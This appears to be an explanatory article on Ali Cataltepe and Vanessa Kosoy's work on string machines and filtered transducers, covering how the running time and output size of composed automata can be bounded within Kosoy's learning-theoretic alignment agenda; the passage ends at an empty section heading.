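# alcatal's work on string machines in Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

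## Who is alcatal, and what was the post meant to do for Kosoy's agenda?

String machines are a mathematical notation for building large automata out of small ones. An automaton is an idealised machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a limited record of what it has read. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, sketched the notation in 2023 as part of her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. Her sketch left open how long such a machine can run and how large its output can grow, and a year later a writer using the name alcatal took up that question.

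alcatal is Ali Cataltepe. The account's profile on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, lists one post, *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024), dated 21 April 2024. In the post, Cataltepe describes the work as a project from the fifth round of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Kosoy was the mentor, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supported the project with a grant. The name comes from a paper to which the post links. Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, present the same results in self-contained form over 14 pages, with the same mentor and the same grant, and MATS lists Ali Cataltepe as its fellow on the paper by Cataltepe and Kosoy. The LessWrong profile shows the same single post, and neither profile offers any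 views on AI risk or policy.

A MATS cohort lasts twelve weeks, so the project had to be small. MATS advertised Kosoy's track on its *Agent Foundations* page, asking for people who could turn a vague mathematical idea into something rigorous, which is a fair description of the job. Cataltepe set out to add a general way to bound running time and a way to stop a machine's output from growing exponentially with its input, both of which Kosoy's framework lacked.

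### What the agenda tries to prove

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. She argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that with such a theory, one could model an AI design and prove inside the model that the design is or isn't aligned. She compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure does not stop anyone from choosing a birthday as a password. A proof of alignment would likewise hold only as far as its assumptions do. But a stated list of assumptions is easier to check than a chain of informal steps, any of which may hide an unstated assumption. She also doubts that experiments are enough without theory, since it is hard to know how a result at one scale or in one architecture carries over to another.

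The theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to those with shorter programs (a formal version of Occam's razor), updates the weights as observations arrive, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and limiting the programs' running time, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" does, typically yields an agent that is computable but still far too slow to use.

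At the other extreme are models that can be learned efficiently. The standard one is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a table that gives the probability of each next state. When there are few states, algorithms can learn an unknown MDP and act almost optimally in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy objects that these models are too limited. They usually have no built-in preference for simple hypotheses, and a short table of states can't describe anything like the real world. The guarantees also assume that every action is reversible, but some actions, such as stepping off a cliff, can't be undone.

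Kosoy wants something in between, which she calls a "frugal" universal prior. A prior is the weighting over hypotheses with which a learner begins, and the hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses it considers. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* requires the prior to favour hypotheses that are simpler to describe, and the class to be rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world. It must also be feasible to find an approximately optimal policy for each hypothesis. Kosoy suggests taking "feasible" to mean polynomial time in the length of the agent's history and the length of the hypothesis's description. Finally, if the environment contains no irreversible mistakes ("traps"), some feasible algorithm must learn with low regret, which is the reward the learner loses compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start.

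Much then depends on the language used to describe hypotheses. AIXI uses the language of all computer programs, which is as rich as possible, but a short program can run for any amount of time or never halt. Kosoy reports that limits imposed from outside work badly, and she suspects this is because they have nothing to do with how programs combine. She is looking for a language in which the way parts combine itself limits the computing resources the whole needs. The 2023 status post lists three candidates: string machines, a language for planning problems that split into independent parts and into different time scales, and a form of logic that incorporates uncertainty. An edit to the entry on string machines points to an "initial foray" with the filtered machines that Cataltepe introduced.

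Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn with a prior of this kind. If they do, a rigorous theory of deep learning would be another way to find it. She gives this route lower priority because academics already work on it and a breakthrough might make AI systems much more capable.

### Hypotheses about computations

Kosoy also has a use for the language in studying what she calls metacognitive agents. A learner ordinarily forms hypotheses about the outside world, but a metacognitive agent has hypotheses about computations, that is, about what a program would output if run. Besides its actions and observations, the agent has an internal interface through which it can run programs and see the results.

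The motivation is the problem of traps, which are mistakes that an agent cannot undo. When traps are possible, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so nobody expects a fast general method. But running a program seldom does lasting harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn about computations by trial and error and use what it learns to approximate the plan it could not calculate directly. It might even improve its own learning algorithm this way.

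Such an agent also needs a hypothesis class for the behaviour of programs. Kosoy proposes tree automata, which read branching expressions instead of flat strings, and more generally string machines. She chose them partly because automata are among the few things that computer scientists know how to learn efficiently. If a learner can run an unknown automaton on any input, and can also propose a guess and receive a counterexample when the guess is wrong, known algorithms identify the automaton with a number of queries polynomial in its number of states. For string machines, Kosoy wants the number of queries to scale with the size of the description instead of the number of states, and the difference between the two is enormous.

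### Small descriptions, enormous machines

A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and letter. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can test whether the letter *a* occurs an even number of times in a string. It starts in "even", switches whenever it reads an *a*, stays put on every other letter, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even". The strings it accepts form a regular language, which is a set containing exactly the strings that some finite automaton accepts. A transducer is an automaton that also builds an output as it reads; one could, for instance, copy a text and double every *a*. The description length of a machine is how much one must write to specify it, which for an ordinary automaton is roughly the size of the table.

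Running the same test for each of 20 letters takes 20 two-state automata. They have 40 states in all, and their tables have 40 × 20 = 800 entries. The textbook way to get a single automaton that accepts a string only when all 20 counts are even is to build the product automaton, which has a state for every combination of the small machines' states. That makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 states and a table of almost 21 million entries.

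No smaller automaton works. If two strings differ in whether some letter occurs an even or an odd number of times, then adding the same letters to the end of both can make every count in the first string even while leaving an odd count in the second. The automaton has to accept the first and reject the second, so it must have been in different states before the letters were added. Each of the 1,048,576 patterns of even and odd counts therefore needs its own state.

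Cataltepe and Kosoy start from the problem that algorithms that learn environments in the form of automata or MDPs often take time that grows with the number of states. Storing *n* small automata takes space proportional to *n*, but their product can have a number of states exponential in *n*. The same growth occurs in models of the world, because *n* objects with *s* possible conditions each have *s*^*n* joint conditions. The running time of such an algorithm grows with the size of the million-state machine, even when the person who specified the problem wrote down only the twenty small ones.

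Cataltepe and Kosoy also argue from practice. Machine-learning systems cope with environments too complex for any table of states. If such a system is in effect approximating a learner whose hypotheses are automata, it must be exploiting some compact structure, since it cannot store an exponentially large table. This argument assumes that automata describe the system well. They may describe a neural network badly, in which case its success would not show which language is right. The argument from the number of states does not need this assumption.

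Krohn–Rhodes theory already described algebraically how finite automata decompose into simpler ones. It avoids the exponential growth, but in its present form it applies only to deterministic finite-state machines. Cataltepe and Kosoy wanted to cover some of the machines that are more powerful than those but less powerful than full computers. They also wanted a practical measure of simplicity for a frugal prior. The ideal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, but no algorithm can compute it in general.

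### The agenda in 2026

Kosoy now leads research at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. Her funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists the team as herself and Alex Appel and names three main areas of work: compositional learning theory (how learners can exploit the fact that regularities in the world are built from parts), metacognitive agents, and the theory of agents that learn about one another. Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher but raised none through the proposal, although the group had spent about $400,000 from other funders over the previous year. She announced two papers in 2025, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* in April and *Ambiguous Online Learning* in June.

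In 2026 the compositional strand produced its first substantial learning results, in a different language. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy 2026) studies how to predict the next symbol of a sequence that has a short description. One kind of description is a straight-line program, a list of rules that expand step by step into exactly one string. For example, if the first rule produces *aa* and each of 19 further rules writes the previous result twice, the rules contain 40 symbols in total and expand into a string of 1,048,576 letters.

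Her algorithm splits the sequence so far into pieces, each a copy of something earlier or a single new symbol, as common file-compression software does. To predict the next symbol, it finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and picks the symbol that followed most often. Each wrong prediction within a piece rules out at least half of the remaining occurrences, so a sequence of *n* symbols in *m* pieces causes at most *m*(1 + log₂ *n*) mistakes. The number of pieces is never larger than the size of the smallest straight-line program, so the number of mistakes is bounded in terms of the length of the sequence's description, as the agenda required. The setting is much simpler than the agenda's, though, because the sequences involve no chance and the predictor takes no actions.

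The trade-off between rich and tractable languages has persisted. In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) handles a more expressive kind of description, in which equations link symbols at regularly spaced positions. The predictor runs in polynomial time and makes few mistakes, but she found no useful limit on how much memory it uses. In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) obtains such a limit by narrowing the language again, and leaves open whether this restriction is necessary.

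None of these results depends on string machines. The bibliography of Kosoy's first paper omits the work with Cataltepe, and the sequels define their measures in other ways. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), which she says she keeps more or less up to date, includes tree automata and category theory but not string machines. No published work appears to extend them. However, no one has shown that the approach fails, and there is still a need for a language that describes interacting agents and computations.

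### Strings as arrows

Cataltepe and Kosoy express their language in category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows, or morphisms, between them. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Every object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. For example, strings form a category with only one object, where every string is an arrow from that object to itself. Composing strings joins them end to end, so *cat* and *nip* compose to *catnip*, and the empty string is the identity.

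A functor is a translation between categories in which translating two arrows and then composing the results gives the same answer as composing the arrows first and then translating. A finite automaton can be seen as a functor. For example, to track whether a string contains an even or odd number of *a*'s, the functor sends the one object to the set of states {even, odd}, the letter *a* to the function that swaps the two states, and every other letter to the function that leaves them alone. The string *abca* then becomes a swap, two steps that do nothing, and another swap, which together return the machine to its starting state, as they should for a string with two *a*'s. Once each letter has a function, the composition rule determines the function for every longer string.

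Many categories also have a side-by-side product, called a monoidal product. It combines an arrow from *A* to *B* and an arrow from *C* to *D* into a single arrow from *A* and *C* together to *B* and *D* together. Mathematicians draw such combinations as boxes joined by lines and call the drawings string diagrams, which is where the "string" in "string machine" comes from. When two automata are placed side by side, their joint states are all the pairs of their individual states. The 20-letter test then becomes a row of twenty two-state boxes, with a device that copies the input to each. The whole diagram can be in any of 1,048,576 joint states, but they don't have to be listed.

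Arrows can also have several inputs, which matters for hypotheses about computations. Addition takes two numbers and returns one, and the expression (2 + 3) × 4 is a diagram in which the output of an addition box feeds a multiplication box. A functor can translate such a diagram just as it translates a string, so one definition covers both automata that read text and automata that read programs. String machines also have inputs and outputs and can be composed, so they are the arrows of a category too, and one machine can output another.

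## How does a string machine work?

Kosoy posted her sketch of string machines on the Alignment Forum in March 2023. She explained them tersely, did not write out the proofs, and warned that the post might contain errors. Cataltepe and Kosoy later gave exact definitions for the deterministic machines, whose behaviour involves no chance, and changed some details.

### From trees to diagrams

Kosoy began with tree automata because programs are often represented as trees. In the tree for (2 + 3) × 4, the multiplication is at the top and the numbers are at the ends of the branches. A tree automaton works upwards from the ends. It gives each number a state, and each operation has a table that turns the states of its parts into a state for the whole. With the states "even" and "odd", the automaton can determine that the result is even without calculating it. Because 2 is even and 3 is odd, their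 sum is odd, and multiplying an odd number by 4, which is even, gives an even number.

But a tree can't share its parts. In (2 + 3) × (2 + 3), the same sum takes up two separate branches, whereas an efficient program would compute it once and use the result twice. The problem gets worse when a learner is unsure what a subroutine returns, because a probabilistic tree automaton treats the results of two copies of the subroutine as independent, even though they must be the same.

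Kosoy therefore moved to diagrams in which a wire can split and carry one result to several places. For uncertain hypotheses, she proposed that all the automata read from a common supply of random bits, so that identical subroutines give related answers. Cataltepe and Kosoy leave out this random version. Kosoy's sketch used cartesian categories, in which copying a box's result must be equivalent to copying its input and running the box twice. Cataltepe and Kosoy use the less restrictive copy-discard categories, in which wires can split or end but that rule need not hold.

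### States, variables and recipes

A transducer in a string machine has states and variables, which are slots that hold pieces of output under construction. Each state has its own list of variables, and each variable has a signature, which specifies the start and end objects of the morphism it can hold. All strings have the same signature, but in a category of arithmetic expressions, a variable might accept only expressions with two inputs and one output.

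Cataltepe and Kosoy combine states and variables in what they call a state category. They start from the category of possible outputs. An object of the state category is a set of states, with a list of variables for each state. An arrow has two parts:

- a function that gives the next state for each current state;
- for each current state, a recipe for every variable that the next state has.

A recipe may use fixed pieces of output and the old variables, which act as placeholders. To compose two arrows, one applies their state functions in turn and substitutes the first arrow's recipes for the placeholders in the second arrow's recipes.

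A transducer is a functor from the category of inputs to the state category of the outputs. It assigns an arrow to each input letter, and the arrow for a longer string is the composite of its letters' arrows. The functor must also respect the side-by-side product.

The morphism that a transducer reads in this way is its primary input. The transducer may also receive auxiliary inputs, which fill its variables at the start. It can insert these into its output but never reads their contents. The starting state is also an input. At the end, the transducer returns its final state and the first few of its variables, so it can use any others as scratch space.

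For example, a transducer with one state and one variable, *v*, can reverse a string. Its recipe for each letter is to put that letter in front of *v*. If *v* starts empty and the transducer reads *abb*, the variable holds *a*, then *ba*, then *bba*. The functor gives the same answer without using the value of *v*. The recipe for *ab* is "*ba*, then *v*", and substituting this into the recipe for *b* gives "*bba*, then *v*". With *cat* as the auxiliary input, the output would be *bbacat*.

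A classical transducer can't reverse a string. Nguyễn and Noûs (2021), in *Comparison-free Polyregular Functions*, describe the usual kind, a sequential transducer, as a finite automaton that adds a word to the end of its output at each step. The first letter of a reversed string is the last letter of the original, so the transducer couldn't write anything until it reached the end of its input. By then it would have to remember the whole string, and a fixed number of states can't distinguish between all possible strings.

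### Twenty small tests

To build a string machine, one draws transducers as boxes and connects outputs to inputs of the same type. A transducer reads the string on its primary input step by step, but only inserts the strings from its auxiliary inputs. For example, two reversing transducers in a row return the original string. The connections may not form a cycle, so there is always an order in which to run the transducers.

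In a reply under her post, Kosoy gave an example of what this wiring saves. The task is to check whether a string is a subsequence of some infinite periodic sequence with period *n*. "Subsequence" here must mean an unbroken stretch, since her test doesn't allow gaps. A string passes if letters *n* places apart always match. With period 3, *abcab* passes, but *abcbb* fails because its first and fourth letters differ.

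Kosoy splits the task into *n* tests. The positions in the string are numbered from 0, and for each *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, one small automaton checks that the letters at positions *k*, *k* + *n*, *k* + 2*n* and so on are all the same. She then turns each automaton into a transducer that outputs its input unchanged if the test succeeds and a failure mark if it doesn't. A transducer that receives a failure mark passes it on. When the *n* transducers are chained, the last one outputs the string only if it passed every test.

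When the period is 2 and the string is *abaa*, the first transducer compares positions 0 and 2, finds an *a* at both, and outputs *abaa*. The second compares positions 1 and 3, finds a *b* and an *a*, and outputs the failure mark. By then it has already copied part of the string into its variable, but it can overwrite the variable, whereas a sequential transducer could not erase what it had already written.

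Suppose *n* is 20 and there are two letters. Each test must track which of 20 positions in the cycle it has reached, and whether it has read no relevant letter yet, is matching *a*, is matching *b*, or has found a mismatch. That takes about 20 × 4 = 80 states per test, or 1,600 for all twenty. A single automaton needs at least 2^20 states, just over a million, because it must store the first 20 letters exactly to check the next 20. The number of states in the chain grows only with the square of *n*.

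The chain saves space but takes more time, because it reads the string twenty times while the single automaton reads it once. Cataltepe and Kosoy call this a trivial trade-off between time and space. Kosoy also gives a parallel version, in which each of the twenty tests receives a copy of the string and a final automaton checks that every answer is "yes". This final automaton is allowed in the language because the order in which it combines the answers doesn't matter.

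Variables can save states in another way. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any possible route leads to acceptance. The textbook conversion to an ordinary automaton uses one state for each set of states the original might be in, so *m* states can become 2^*m*. Kosoy's transducer instead has a single state and *m* variables, one for each state of the original. A variable holds an arrow *b* if the automaton could be in the corresponding state, and an identity arrow otherwise. The arrow *b* is chosen so that *b* followed by *b* equals *b*, so composing several variables gives *b* if at least one of them holds *b*. The trick requires an output category with a non-identity arrow of this kind. Strings don't have one, because writing a letter twice always makes a longer string.

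### Machines that build machines

A transducer whose outputs are string machines reads a string and writes a diagram. Running the diagram requires another component, the meta-vertex, which receives a machine and the input data the machine expects, runs the machine on that data, and returns the result.

For example, a small machine might delete the first letter of a string. A transducer can read any string and write one copy of this machine for each letter, so *abb* produces a chain of three. A meta-vertex that runs this chain on *catnip* returns *nip*. An ordinary diagram has a fixed number of boxes, but here the length of the string the transducer reads determines the number of deletions, as in a program with a loop.

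Loops might let a machine run forever. Kosoy at first thought that a machine could build a copy of itself from its input, run the copy on the same input, and so on forever. She later noticed that this requires a transducer to write a diagram that contains the same transducer, which plain string machines shouldn't be able to do. She still thinks it is possible in a richer version of the language, where wires can carry transducers as data.

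Kosoy gives each machine a level to rule out endless loops. Machines at level 0 have no meta-vertices. A meta-vertex in a level *k* machine may run only machines below level *k*. The machine that shortened *catnip* is at level 1 because the chain it builds has no meta-vertices.

The guarantee that a string machine stops follows by induction on its level. A level-0 machine stops because it has finitely many transducers and each reads a finite input once. A level-1 machine works the same way, except that its meta-vertices also run level-0 machines, which stop. The same argument applies to every higher level. The argument doesn't limit how long a machine runs before it stops, because the diagrams the machine builds may be very large.

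Cataltepe and Kosoy's formal definition lets a meta-vertex accept machines at any level *k*′ ≤ *k*, which includes level *k* itself. This looks like a mistake, since the induction works only if the level falls each time. They allow the levels to come from any partially ordered set but guarantee termination only for the natural numbers. The restriction matters because fractions, for example, could fall from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on forever. Kosoy suggested that the levels could also be ordinals, which extend the natural numbers to infinite values. A machine at the first infinite level could use its input to determine a finite number of levels, and it would still stop because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

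### Relatives in automata theory

Kosoy wrote in a footnote that she didn't know whether automata theorists already had a name for her transducers in the special case of strings. Automata theorists have studied a very similar machine, the streaming string transducer, since Alur and Černý introduced it in 2010 (Filiot and Reynier, 2014, *On Streaming String Transducers and HDT0L Systems*). It has finitely many states and a set of registers that hold strings. At each letter, it fills its registers by joining old contents and new letters. Nguyễn and Noûs give an example that uses one register to turn 1234 into 4321, by the same method as the reversal of *abb*.

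Alur and Černý's original version is "copyless", meaning each update can use a register's old content at most once. Kosoy's sketch has no such rule. Filiot and Reynier studied the version with free copying and proved that an algorithm can decide whether two of these transducers always give the same output. Some basic questions about Kosoy's machines therefore already have answers, at least for single transducers on strings.

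The categorical treatment also has precedents. *Automata Minimization* (Colcombet and Petrişan, 2017) describes automata and transducers as functors from a category of inputs to a category of outputs, and gives conditions under which a smallest equivalent automaton exists. *Learning automata and transducers* (2020) applies the same view to learning, with deterministic automata, weighted automata and a class of transducers as examples. The smallest automaton in this theory is the one with the fewest states, but for the test with period 20, even that automaton has more than a million states.

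The closest match to the state category is in *Implicit automata in typed λ-calculi II* (Nguyễn, Noûs and Pradic, 2020). The paper first defines a category of register updates for machines with one state, then applies a standard construction that adds a finite set of states. An arrow in the resulting category assigns a next state and a register update to each current state, much as in Cataltepe and Kosoy's definition. Cataltepe and Kosoy cite none of this work.

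Cataltepe and Kosoy compare their language with Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks a finite automaton into a cascade of simple machines, where each machine sees the input and the states of the machines before it. String machines can express such cascades. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton has a decomposition of this kind, but Cataltepe and Kosoy offer no comparable method for finding a small string machine that does the same job as a given large automaton.

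Among categorical approaches, Cataltepe and Kosoy cite Earnshaw and Sobociński, who study automata that recognise string diagrams but are less concerned with turning one diagram into another. Boccali and colleagues construct a category of automata that could in principle support machines that build machines, and Niu and Spivak describe automata through polynomial functors. Cataltepe and Kosoy object that neither of the last two approaches aims at compact or tractable descriptions.

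### Gaps in the foundations

Kosoy was unsure whether two transducers in a row are always equivalent to a single transducer. For strings, research on streaming transducers largely settles this, and the answer is no if transducers may copy their variables freely. Such a transducer can double a variable at every letter and so turn *n* letters into 2^*n*, and two in a row can produce 2^(2^*n*) letters. A single transducer with finitely many states and variables can't produce output that long, because each letter of input multiplies the length of what it has stored by at most a roughly constant factor. Nguyễn and Noûs report the same result for streaming transducers with free copying.

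Two copyless transducers can always be merged into a single copyless transducer. Joost Engelfriet found that the original method for merging them could produce a transducer that copies. In *Composing Copyless Streaming String Transducers*, Alur, Dohmen and Trivedi (2022) showed how to remove this copying. The question remains open for Cataltepe and Kosoy's restricted machines, which allow limited copying. The definition of a string machine doesn't depend on the answer, because it includes all finite diagrams of transducers, but a theorem about single transducers doesn't automatically extend to diagrams.

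Kosoy believed the difficulty disappeared in closed categories, where the arrows between two objects can themselves be carried on a wire as data. David Jaz Myers then found an error in that section of her post. She added a note that she no longer had a working construction there, though she thought changing the setting would probably fix it. Cataltepe and Kosoy introduced their hierarchy of levels partly to rely less on closed categories.

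Cataltepe and Kosoy also point out that it is unclear whether their state-category construction is a 2-functor. A 2-functor translates categories, functors between categories, and natural transformations, which systematically convert one functor's results into another's. The construction may fail on natural transformations. Suppose a variable holds an arrow from *F*(*X*) to *F*(*Y*) that must be converted into an arrow from *G*(*X*) to *G*(*Y*). The natural transformation supplies arrows from *F*(*X*) to *G*(*X*) and from *F*(*Y*) to *G*(*Y*), but none from *G*(*X*), where the new arrow has to begin. This problem goes away if the natural transformation is reversible. Their proofs about running time never rely on the construction being a 2-functor, so the gap affects the general theory more than their own results.

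## How does the post keep running time under control?

A transducer can double a variable at every letter it reads, so its output can grow exponentially. Kosoy noticed this problem when she sketched string machines, and suggested that the categories should come with a size measure for their morphisms and that most transducers should increase the size by only a fixed amount per step. Cataltepe and Kosoy turn this suggestion into what they call filtered transducers.

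### Measuring size

A filtered set is a set in which every element has a degree, a natural number that represents its size. A map between filtered sets cannot raise the degree of an element. The degree of a pair is the sum of the degrees of its elements.

In the categories that Cataltepe and Kosoy use, the arrows between any two objects form a filtered set. Composition maps a pair of arrows to their composite without raising the degree, so the composite's degree is at most the sum of the two arrows' degrees. Identity arrows have degree 0. For strings, the degree can be the length: *cat* and *nip* have degree 3 each, and *catnip* has degree 6. The composite's degree can also be less than the sum. For example, if an arrow *b* has degree 1 and *b* followed by *b* equals *b*, the composite still has degree 1.

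Because degrees add, two copies of a string count as twice the size of one. Cataltepe and Kosoy mention another way to pair filtered sets, in which a pair has the larger of the two degrees, but they don't use it. Under that rule, two copies would count as the same size as one.

### A budget for each variable

Each variable in each state has a degree *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are natural numbers specified in the transducer's design and *x* stands for material whose size isn't known in advance. The degree of a recipe is the sum of the degrees of its fixed pieces and of the old variables it uses, counting each variable as often as it appears. One degree is within another only if each of its coefficients is no larger than the matching coefficient of the other.

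The central rule says how much a recipe may write. When the transducer reads an input of degree *L*, the recipe for a variable of degree *ax* + *b* may have degree at most

*a*(*x* + *L*) + *b* = *ax* + (*aL* + *b*).

A longer input therefore allows more fixed material, but the coefficient of *x* stays at *a* however much the transducer reads.

The reversing transducer from the previous section obeys the rule if its variable *v* has degree *x*. Its recipe puts one letter in front of *v*, and the result has degree *x* + 1, which is exactly what a letter of degree 1 allows. The recipe that writes *v* twice has degree 2*x*, which is too much. Giving *v* a degree with a larger coefficient doesn't help, because writing *v* twice doubles that coefficient too. If *v* has degree *ax* + *b*, the result has degree 2*ax* + 2*b*.

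It is enough to check the rule for single letters. Suppose the transducer reads a piece of degree *L*₁ and then a piece of degree *L*₂. The recipe for the second piece has degree at most *ax* + *aL*₂ + *b*. Substituting the first piece's recipes for the old variables raises the bound on each variable's degree by *L*₁ times its coefficient of *x*. These coefficients add up to at most *a*, so the substitution adds at most *aL*₁. The total is at most *ax* + *a*(*L*₁ + *L*₂) + *b*, as the rule requires for the two pieces together.

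The rule also excludes some harmless transducers, such as one that reverses each word of a text but keeps the words in order. The obvious program builds the current word in a variable *w*. At the space after each word, it appends *w* to a second variable *v* and empties *w*. The output is exactly as long as the input. But the recipe "*v*, then *w*" has to fit within the budget of *v* alone, so *w* would need a coefficient of 0, and then it couldn't collect letters. Extra states only postpone the problem, since there are finitely many of them and the text can have any number of words. The copyless transducers of automata theory allow this program because it uses each variable only once per step.

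### What one transducer can write

Proposition 1 of the post (3.1 in the paper) puts a fixed limit on how many copies of any auxiliary input a transducer's output can contain, however long the primary input is. The limit holds if the transducer has finitely many output states and every variable in the starting states has a coefficient *a* of at least 1.

The proof uses the largest coefficient of *x* in any variable, which exists because finitely many states have finitely many variables between them. Each copy of an auxiliary input adds at least 1 to the coefficient of the recipe that contains it, so no recipe can contain more copies than this largest coefficient.

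Both assumptions are necessary. A transducer with infinitely many states could give *v* the degree 2^*k* · *x* in state *k* and write *v* twice on each move from state *k* to state *k* + 1. Every step would obey the rule, but the length of *v* would keep doubling. A variable of degree 0 allows the same doubling with a single state, because two copies still have a total degree of 0, even though the variable may contain a long auxiliary input.

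Proposition 2 (3.2 in the paper) makes the same assumptions and limits the size of the output. For each output there are fixed numbers *p*, *q* and *r* such that

output ≤ *p* × (primary input) + *q* × (largest auxiliary input) + *r*,

where each quantity is a degree. The number of copies is limited by Proposition 1, and the central rule limits everything else in the recipe. Cataltepe and Kosoy call the three numbers the output degree. They set *p* to the largest coefficient of *x* that the output variable has in any output state, and *r* to its largest constant term. To get *q*, they divide *p* by the smallest coefficient of any starting variable and round down.

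For example, a transducer can write each letter it reads twice in front of *v* if *v* has degree 2*x*. Then *p* is 2, *q* is 2/2 = 1, and *r* is 0. If *v* starts as *cat* and the transducer reads *abb*, the output is *bbbbaacat*. Its length is nine letters, which equals the bound of 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9.

### From size to time

Transducers read only their primary inputs, so Cataltepe and Kosoy add up the degrees of all the primary inputs in a machine. They call the sum the internal total primary input degree, or IPD, and use it as a stand-in for running time. This assumes, as they state in a figure caption, that the time a transducer takes is proportional to the degree of the step it performs. Converting IPD to actual time requires a model of computation and a bound on how long a single transducer runs in it.

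By Corollary 2.1 (3.2.1 in the paper), the IPD of a fixed machine without meta-vertices grows at most linearly with the total size of its inputs if all its transducers satisfy the two assumptions. By Proposition 2, the first transducer's output size is at most linear in the size of its inputs. If a second transducer takes that output as an input, its output size is also at most linear in the size of the machine's inputs, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. The wires form no cycle, so the argument reaches every transducer after finitely many steps.

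In a remark, Cataltepe and Kosoy relax one assumption by allowing starting variables with *a* = 0, provided that *b* is at least 1. A transducer can then insert a copy of its auxiliary input for each letter it reads. With a primary input of 100 letters and an auxiliary input of 50, it can write 5,000 letters. The output is limited by the product of the two sizes, and the IPD of a fixed machine is at most polynomial in the size of its inputs.

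### Long chains

The corollary holds for each machine separately, and the multiplier in its linear bound may be enormous. This matters because a meta-vertex can run chains whose length depends on the data. If each of the *N* transducers in a chain doubles its primary input, a string of length *n* produces primary inputs of length *n*, 2*n*, 4*n* and so on, up to 2^(*N*−1) · *n*. The IPD is their sum, *n*(2^*N* − 1). When *n* = 10, it is 10,230 for ten transducers and 10,485,750 for twenty.

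The growth is much slower if doubling is rare. Suppose that only ten of 1,024 transducers double, and that the others never lengthen what they read. On a string of ten letters, no primary input is longer than 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 letters, so the IPD is at most 1,024 × 10,240, or about 10.5 million. If all 1,024 doubled, the IPD would have 310 digits. Ten is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. Likewise, if only log₂ *N* of *N* transducers double, the IPD on a string of *n* letters is at most *nN*², because 2^(log₂ *N*) is *N*.

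Proposition 3 (3.3 in the paper) generalises this. It concerns a family of machines in which each machine adds one transducer to the previous one and takes the same outside inputs. Each time an output feeds the primary input of the new transducer, that output has its own *p*, *q* and *r*. The proposition says that the IPD grows at most polynomially with the number of transducers, *N*, under three conditions:

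- *r* grows at most polynomially with *N*. Otherwise the *N*th transducer could add 2^*N* letters of its own, and the IPD would explode without any multiplication.
- *p* + *q* stays below some fixed number. An output is at most *p* + *q* times as large as the largest input, plus *r*, so this limits how much one transducer can multiply.
- *p* + *q* is greater than 1 at most O(log *N*) times, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log *N*.

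The second and third conditions work together. Multiplying by 3 ten times gives a factor of 59,049, and multiplying by 3 log₂ *N* times gives about *N*^1.58, which is polynomial. But multiplying by *N* that many times would give *N*^(log₂ *N*), which eventually outgrows every polynomial.

Cataltepe and Kosoy illustrate the difference between the two kinds of input with a grid of doubling transducers, *h* rows high and *w* columns wide. Vertical wires lead to primary inputs and horizontal wires to auxiliary inputs. They label the output exp(*h* · *w*), the growth expected if every transducer doubled the same material, but give the IPD as only O(*w* · 2^*h*). A route through primary inputs alone runs down one column and meets at most *h* doublings. For a ten-by-ten grid, the labels correspond to about 10^30 letters of output and an IPD of about 10,000. The IPD figure holds only if the material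 on the horizontal wires stays out of the downward outputs, since the next row would otherwise have to read it.

The grid also shows how much the assumption about time matters. No computer can write out 10^30 letters in 10,000 steps, so IPD is a sensible measure of time only if the computer stores a repeated piece once and refers back to it, as a straight-line program does.

### Are the conditions right?

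The third condition is very strict. The reversing transducer has one variable of degree *x*, so *p* and *q* are both 1 and sum to 2. The transducer counts as multiplying, although its output is only as long as its two inputs combined. A chain of 1,024 reversing transducers whose variables start empty has an IPD of only 10,240 on a ten-letter string, but it violates the condition 1,024 times.

If the reversing transducer receives *abb* as both its primary and its auxiliary input, it writes *bbaabb*, and a chain wired this way doubles the string at every step. The numbers *p* and *q* are the same whether or not the chain is wired this way, because they describe the transducer without its wiring.

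With strings, however, Proposition 3's condition rules out every long chain of transducers that output a string, even the chain of periodicity tests, which only pass a string along. Strings form a category with only one object, so a string transducer has the same states and variables at the end as at the start, and its output variable is also one of its starting variables. The coefficient of that variable can't be less than the smallest starting coefficient, so *q* is at least 1. The assumption behind Proposition 1 makes *p* at least 1 too, so every string transducer that outputs a string counts as multiplying. A finer condition would help when the auxiliary inputs stay below a fixed size, because their contribution can then go into *r*, and only transducers with *p* greater than 1 need to count as multiplying.

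The conditions are also too weak in one respect. The proof assumes that each new primary input is at most a fixed multiple of the IPD so far, plus *r*, but IPD leaves out the auxiliary inputs. A hundred transducers could each read a short string as their primary input and double a long one that arrives as an auxiliary input, which would add little to the IPD. If the next transducer read the long string as its primary input, the IPD would jump by at least 2^100 in one step. A family that doubles the long string at every step but reads it as a primary input only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on can satisfy all three conditions, at least in categories with more than one object, and its IPD grows exponentially. Applying the conditions to the auxiliary wires as well would fix this.

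### Short descriptions of slow machines

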